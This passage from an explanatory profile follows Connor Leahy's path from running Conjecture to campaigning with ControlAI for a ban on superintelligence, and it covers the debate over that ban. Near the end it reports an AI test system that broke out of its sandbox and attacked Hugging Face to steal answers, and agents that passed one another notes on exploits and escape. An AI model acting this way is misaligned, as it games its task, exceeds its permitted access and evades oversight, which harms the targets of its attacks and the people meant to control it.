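| 2. Language | CTAC, a cross between a programming language and written instructions to a model | early proof of concept |
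| 3. More tasks | ways to combine many small programs and still understand the whole | some internal tools, not ready for release |
| 4. Harder tasks | teaching a model facts one at a time and checking what it learned from each | speculative research |
| 5. CoEm | programs that reason through difficult problems as people do | long-term goal, with some work done |

Leahy and Alfour noted that the phases overlapped in practice. One inspiration for the third was Voyager, a research system in which GPT-4 plays the video game Minecraft by writing short programs, which it saves and reuses for harder tasks. Such a system can gain abilities as programs that people can read, without changing the underlying model. But Voyager's collection became cluttered with overly specific programs, including one for catching five fish. Leahy and Alfour saw keeping such collections orderly as the key problem of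 that phase.

Tactics was the part customers could try. It handled databases, user accounts and other routine tasks, and let a developer call a language model in a single line of code. Later in December, Conjecture published instructions for making simple games with it. Conjecture's undated product page, *Tactics*, described the tool as the foundation of Cognitive Emulation and advertised for new partners.

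Tactics also let developers switch between outside model providers. Conjecture therefore didn't need to compete on model size, but its customers' use of Tactics could bring revenue to the companies that trained leading models. In this, Conjecture had accepted the milder of the two outcomes the critics had foreseen. It had also given up one of Leahy's original reasons for combining research and products, that both would run on models the company had trained itself.

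The most ambitious research in the roadmap was too expensive for the company to pursue. Leahy and Alfour wanted to train "Empty Language Models", which would first learn patterns of reasoning without facts. Developers could then add facts one by one and observe what the model concluded from each. Leahy and Alfour called this the philosopher's stone of turning AI into software engineering and invited readers to fund it. In the meantime, they worked on fine-tuning, which adjusts an existing model and costs less.

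Conjecture's known investment of about $10 million is one percent of the billion dollars that Leahy had hoped the company would learn to turn into research teams. Spread over 20 people for three years, it comes to about $167,000 per person a year, which might cover a London team but would leave little for training large models. The company may have raised more after 2022, and it had some customers, but Leahy gave no revenue figure in the anniversary review or the roadmap. Nothing he published in 2024 shows that sales paid for the broad research programme he had described in 2022.

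By then he was also joking about the investors he had once preferred to donors. In the roadmap, he and Alfour compared the spread of low-quality AI content to a tumour, growing while harming everything around it, and added that this sounded like "a great VC investment". The joke was about the wider industry, and they were still inviting companies to work with them. But they wrote that the whole roadmap assumed humanity would choose not to go straight for superintelligence. They referred readers to *A Narrow Path*, a set of policy proposals, for how that might happen.

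## From running a company to campaigning for a ban, 2022 to 2026

Conjecture's founders were slow to accept that their plan depended on what everyone else built. In the November 2022 retrospective, Leahy and his co-authors wrote that they had set up the company mainly for technical work and had been "initially dismissive" of coordination, which in its strongest form means laboratories or governments agreeing to slow, limit or stop dangerous AI development. By that November they were working on coordination directly.

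The founders had changed their minds for several reasons. Other alignment labs were more willing to cooperate than they had expected, running workshops and giving feedback. Alignment researchers argued in good faith and changed their views, so public debates might change what people worked on. Many machine learning specialists had never heard a strong technical argument for worrying about alignment, and repeated conversations might persuade some of them. The founders also saw a risk that these conversations could make someone more enthusiastic about capabilities.

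This coordination did not require anyone to stop anything. Conjecture had less success when it asked more of others. It had published its secrecy policy partly so that others would adopt similar rules. Many people praised the policy, but no other organisation had publicly committed to one like it, and the founders knew of only one that had done so privately. They also wrote that their coordination efforts had not slowed capabilities relative to safety.

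### A danger that better software would not remove

On a Future of Life Institute podcast in early 2023, Leahy explained why he thought fairly ordinary AI could cause a catastrophe. He imagined a system no cleverer than an average person that had read every book, never tired, ran in many copies at once and had no scruples. Then he imagined a hostile intelligence service with a hundred such systems, but each as bright as the mathematician John von Neumann. He said everyone he had talked to in security work would admit they had no defence.

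He argued more broadly that societies cope well with small and medium shocks but badly with very large ones. He described senior officials in one government who realised that nothing could stop a teenager from flying a drone loaded with dynamite through their office window. Nobody had thought of the problem before, and they had since fixed it.

Leahy thought the hostile intelligence service was one of the better outcomes. He considered it more likely that people would build ever more general systems, use them for harmless office work and coding, and trust them until they suddenly began to act for reasons nobody understood. He gave a small example from Conjecture. When researchers asked for a random number, one GPT model spread its choices fairly evenly, while a version trained to follow instructions put almost all the probability on two numbers. Leahy didn't think OpenAI had intended this,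 and newer models no longer did it. But he worried that the same training might have instilled other preferences that no one had noticed.

The hostile intelligence service is the harder case for a safety company, because its AI does exactly what its users want. Conjecture could have made software completely obedient and predictable and still not prevented that catastrophe, because someone would also have to control who could build and use such systems. Leahy had also grown warier of technical research. In a talk at MIT in March 2023, he argued that interpretability, one of Conjecture's first specialities, would probably do more harm than good by default.

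### From laboratories to governments

Between 2023 and 2026, Leahy supported a series of public demands, some broad and some narrow, and increasingly addressed them to governments.

| Date | Occasion | What Leahy supported | Who would have to act |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| March 2023 | open letter from the Future of Life Institute | a pause of at least six months in training systems more powerful than GPT-4 | AI laboratories |
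| May 2023 | Statement on AI Risk | treating extinction from AI as a global priority | nobody in particular |
| November 2023 | AI Safety Summit in Britain | a pause in the development of AGI | governments |
| January 2024 | interview with Time magazine | regulating deepfakes, realistic fakes of real people, as a first step | governments |
| August 2026 | interview as a ControlAI director | a worldwide ban on superintelligence | all governments |

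The March 2023 letter called on governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories didn't pause quickly. The laboratories didn't pause, and two months later the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind joined Leahy in signing the Statement on AI Risk, a single sentence that listed the danger alongside pandemics and nuclear war. They evidently agreed that AI might kill everyone, but they kept building it.

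That October, Leahy and Gabriel Alfour criticised people who said in private that it would be great if AGI progress stopped, but campaigned for something weaker because they thought a halt was unrealistic. They had heard this from investors, politicians and business contacts as well as members of the AI safety community. They objected to it both as dishonest and as bad strategy, because a halt will keep looking unrealistic as long as the people who want one stay quiet.

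Leahy attended the November summit as Conjecture's chief executive. He was already working with ControlAI, then a new campaign group, to press governments for a pause. He accused the large AI companies of trying to evade oversight and warned that if people built systems more capable than themselves and failed to control them, "the future belongs to them, not us".

Running a company helped Leahy get a hearing. The Guardian called him a "tech boss" in a headline when he predicted that the summit might achieve very little. Running Conjecture also gave him a commercial interest in the outcome, because a pause on anything stronger than GPT-4 would have held back the leading laboratories without affecting Conjecture, which had promised to stay behind them. But Conjecture had made that promise a year before the letter, and a company hoping to profit from a general boom in AI had reasons to keep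 its chief executive from telling governments to end it.

One reader of an outside account of Conjecture's strategy wrote that they had known the company mainly for Cognitive Emulation and had missed the larger plan. The reader also thought some adversarial communication was necessary. By then the campaign had become a second line of work at Conjecture, and the company's technical plans depended on the campaign's success.

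### *The Compendium*

Leahy and Alfour published the fullest joint statement of that larger plan in late 2024, with Chris Scammell, a co-author of the 2022 retrospective; Adam Shimi, who had run the Refine incubator; and Andrea Miotti of ControlAI. They introduced it as the "comprehensive worldview" document that the debate about AI had lacked. They promised to keep revising it and asked readers for comments, whether or not they agreed with it.

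The argument on the opening page of *The Compendium* has four steps:

1. "Ideologically motivated companies" are racing to build AI that is smarter than people.
2. The largest technology companies back them, and governments are being drawn in.
3. Nobody knows how to keep control of an AI that can outsmart its makers.
4. If any of the racers succeeds, humanity therefore risks extinction.

The conclusion depends most on the third step. If that step is true, it doesn't matter which company wins the race or how sincerely its founders care about safety, so a company founded to reduce the risk is as dangerous as any other once it joins. Someone can accept the step today and still reject the conclusion if they think researchers may learn to control such systems before anyone builds one. Conjecture had raised its money on roughly that hope.

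The word "ideologically" echoes what Conjecture's leaders had told their critics in 2023, that the big laboratories were racing by choice. On that account, the profit motive sustains the race but didn't start it, and turning every AI company into a nonprofit would not end it.

Whether the criticism covers a company like Conjecture depends on how one reads the first step. The opening summary of *The Compendium* deals with companies racing towards smarter-than-human AI and doesn't discuss small safety companies. Conjecture's stated aims put it outside that race, but its customers' use of Tactics could bring revenue to the companies the document condemned. The fair reading is that the main criticism didn't apply to Conjecture, but that it could be criticised, less seriously, as a customer of the racing companies.

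### The end of Conjecture

In March 2026, Leahy announced in a retrospective on his personal site that Conjecture, which he had led for four years, was winding down. He was joining ControlAI, a nonprofit, as its US Director.

Leahy's decisions to close Conjecture and to take his next job were separate, and each could have had reasons other than his view of for-profit safety work. A small company may run short of money or customers even if its founder still believes in the for-profit model. Someone who expects superintelligence within a few years may leave a research programme that needs longer, whoever is funding it. Anyone who took seriously the political condition in Conjecture's 2024 roadmap also had reason to work on the politics first.

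In 2022, Leahy imagined a change in which donors would pay for the same alignment research. Four years later, he instead moved to an organisation that mainly applies political pressure.

Sources disagree about his earlier position at ControlAI. Longterm Wiki's *Personnel* lists him as "Co-Founder & Advisor" from November 2023, based on an automated check of one outside text that called him a co-founder. Accounts that draw on his 2026 announcement describe him as a former adviser. He was working with ControlAI by October 2023, which makes the November founding date doubtful. The evidence that he was an adviser is stronger, though he may also have helped start the group.

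### What ControlAI can show

ControlAI wants governments to prohibit superintelligence everywhere. On its home page, *Superintelligent AI*, it defines superintelligence as AI more powerful than any individual, company or nation, and warns that it could arrive before 2030. ControlAI tells the public about the danger, helps people write to their representatives, and briefs lawmakers, most of whom, it believes, have never heard of the problem.

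By August 2026 the group said it had briefed more than 400 lawmakers in the United States, Britain, Canada and Germany since November 2024. It listed more than 125 supporters in the British parliament and more than 30 in Canada's. The British supporters included Viscount Camrose, a former minister for AI, and the Labour MP Anneliese Dodds. Leahy has testified before Canada's House of Commons.

This is a lot of access for a small campaign, but it is less certain how many votes the campaign has. Its British supporters make up less than a tenth of the members of the two houses, and a lawmaker can support a campaign against extinction without being ready to vote for a ban. The endorsements on the home page also vary in how far they support a ban. Mary Robinson, a former president of Ireland, says that governments can't leave the matter to companies' voluntary promises and need an international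 agreement. Lord Browne, a former British defence secretary, says that control must come first. Neither statement rules out building superintelligence once someone has learned to control it.

On that page, ControlAI gives no count of supporters in the United States, the country Leahy is responsible for. The campaign gained a bill there in September 2026, when Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act. Offenders would face up to 20 years in prison, a penalty modelled on the one for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons, according to Global News' *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed in U.S. as rogue agent concerns ramp up*. Perrigo's *The Growing Push to Ban Superintelligent AI* (2026) reports that a bill in Britain had the same aim, and links both bills to fears of powerful systems escaping human control.

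Those fears make it hard to say how much ControlAI contributed. It had spent years preparing the argument, but recent incidents had given lawmakers reasons of their own. Two weeks after Perrigo's article, Miotti (2026) urged governments to act without waiting for another warning shot in *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can*. The American bill is still in committee, and neither it nor the briefings can meet the standard Conjecture's founders set for themselves in 2022, which was whether their efforts slowed capabilities relative to safety.

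### Leahy's case in 2026, and the replies

"Superintelligence is not a weapon or tool - it's an adversary," Leahy said in an August interview, as quoted in the summary by Ashby (2026), in *AI Whistleblower WARNS They Are Not Telling You What's Coming*. He said that any country that built it would be destroyed, so being first would bring no advantage. He estimated that the situation would become catastrophic in two or three years, and he wasn't sure whether the point of no return had already passed. He was more hopeful about governments than about technology companies, and said that military veterans understood the danger immediately.

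His main example was an AI system that OpenAI was testing in a sandbox, a computer environment meant to be cut off from the internet. When the system struggled with its task, it found a previously unknown software flaw, broke out and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, to steal the answers. OpenAI later found that several AI agents had been leaving one another notes about exploits and ways to escape. In late September, Leahy said in a New York Post report on potential safety incidents at AI companies that models had been "doing things they were told not to do", and he questioned whether some of these acts were crimes.

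According to Ashby, Leahy also said that companies kept racing because it raised their stock valuations, whereas *The Compendium* attributes the race to ideology. Ashby's summary is informal and jokey, so the wording may not be Leahy's. The two explanations may also both be true, since founders can want both power and money. But if valuations do drive the race, a safety company's dependence on investors is a more serious flaw than Conjecture's leaders acknowledged in 2023.

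Critics of a ban have a strong objection to its wording. Nobody can test whether a system is more powerful than any nation until it exists, and by then a ban would be too late. Lawmakers therefore have to prohibit something earlier, and the Sanders and Casar bill covers systems with certain "precursor" traits. In November 2026, Reason magazine objected in *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI...* that the bill covers existing technology. A narrower law would spare useful products but leave less time to react. Casar seems to have felt some of this pressure, since that month he named a narrower ban, on AI that builds better AI, as a priority for the next Congress.

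A ban would also be difficult to enforce. Large training runs need many chips, which inspectors can count, but researchers might find ways to train models far more cheaply, which is partly why Conjecture wrote its own secrecy policy. Each such discovery would make a secret project easier to hide.

Whether governments would cheat on a ban depends on what they think they would gain. If ministers expect a superintelligence to obey the country that builds it, they have a reason to race a rival's project and could use a treaty to get ahead in secret. If they agree with Leahy that it would destroy its makers, they would gain nothing by cheating and would have every reason to stop the rival. A ban would therefore work best among governments that share his view, which is why ControlAI puts so much effort into persuasion. It would work worst with a government that sees a modest chance of controlling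 a superintelligence and expects its rivals to try to build one anyway.

Leahy has revised his account of the AI race as more competitors have joined it. In an exchange collected in *All of Connor Leahy's Comments + Replies*, a reader challenged him over a remark he had made on a podcast about two years earlier. He answered that at the time only American companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic had been stoking the race, and that others had since joined it. "I update a lot," he added. If he is right about the earlier period, the United States could have stopped the race by itself then. ControlAI now demands that nobody build superintelligence anywhere, which would require many countries to agree.

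People who defend safety work inside AI companies can point to Leahy's own evidence. OpenAI itself found the agents' notes to one another, and outsiders seldom have that kind of access. Even in the random-number experiment, Conjecture first misidentified how the model had been trained and then had to rely on OpenAI's account. A legal ban on precursor traits would also need people who know how to test for them. And if Leahy's estimate of two or three years is right, legislation may come too late, while a safety team can work on the models that exist now.

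The weakness of this reply is that the company can dismiss the team. In *Nobody Is Prepared for Superintelligent AI*, a ControlAI newsletter written with Miotti, Bilge (2026) cited a Financial Times report that OpenAI had dismantled its Preparedness team, which judged whether models had crossed a danger threshold. Days earlier, OpenAI had announced that it could no longer rule out that one of its models had "critical" hacking abilities, the highest danger rating in its own framework.

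This doubt extends beyond campaigners. According to the post *did the alignment community underestimate its power*, Richard Ngo, a former OpenAI researcher, listed among the alignment community's mistakes trusting Anthropic too much, as people had once trusted OpenAI, and doing alignment research that closely resembles work on capabilities. Defenders can answer that both mistakes are reasons to give internal teams legal protection and outside inspectors, which a government could require without banning anything. Leahy would object, based on the third step of *The Compendium*, that inspectors can report that a company has lost control of a superintelligence but can't restore that control.
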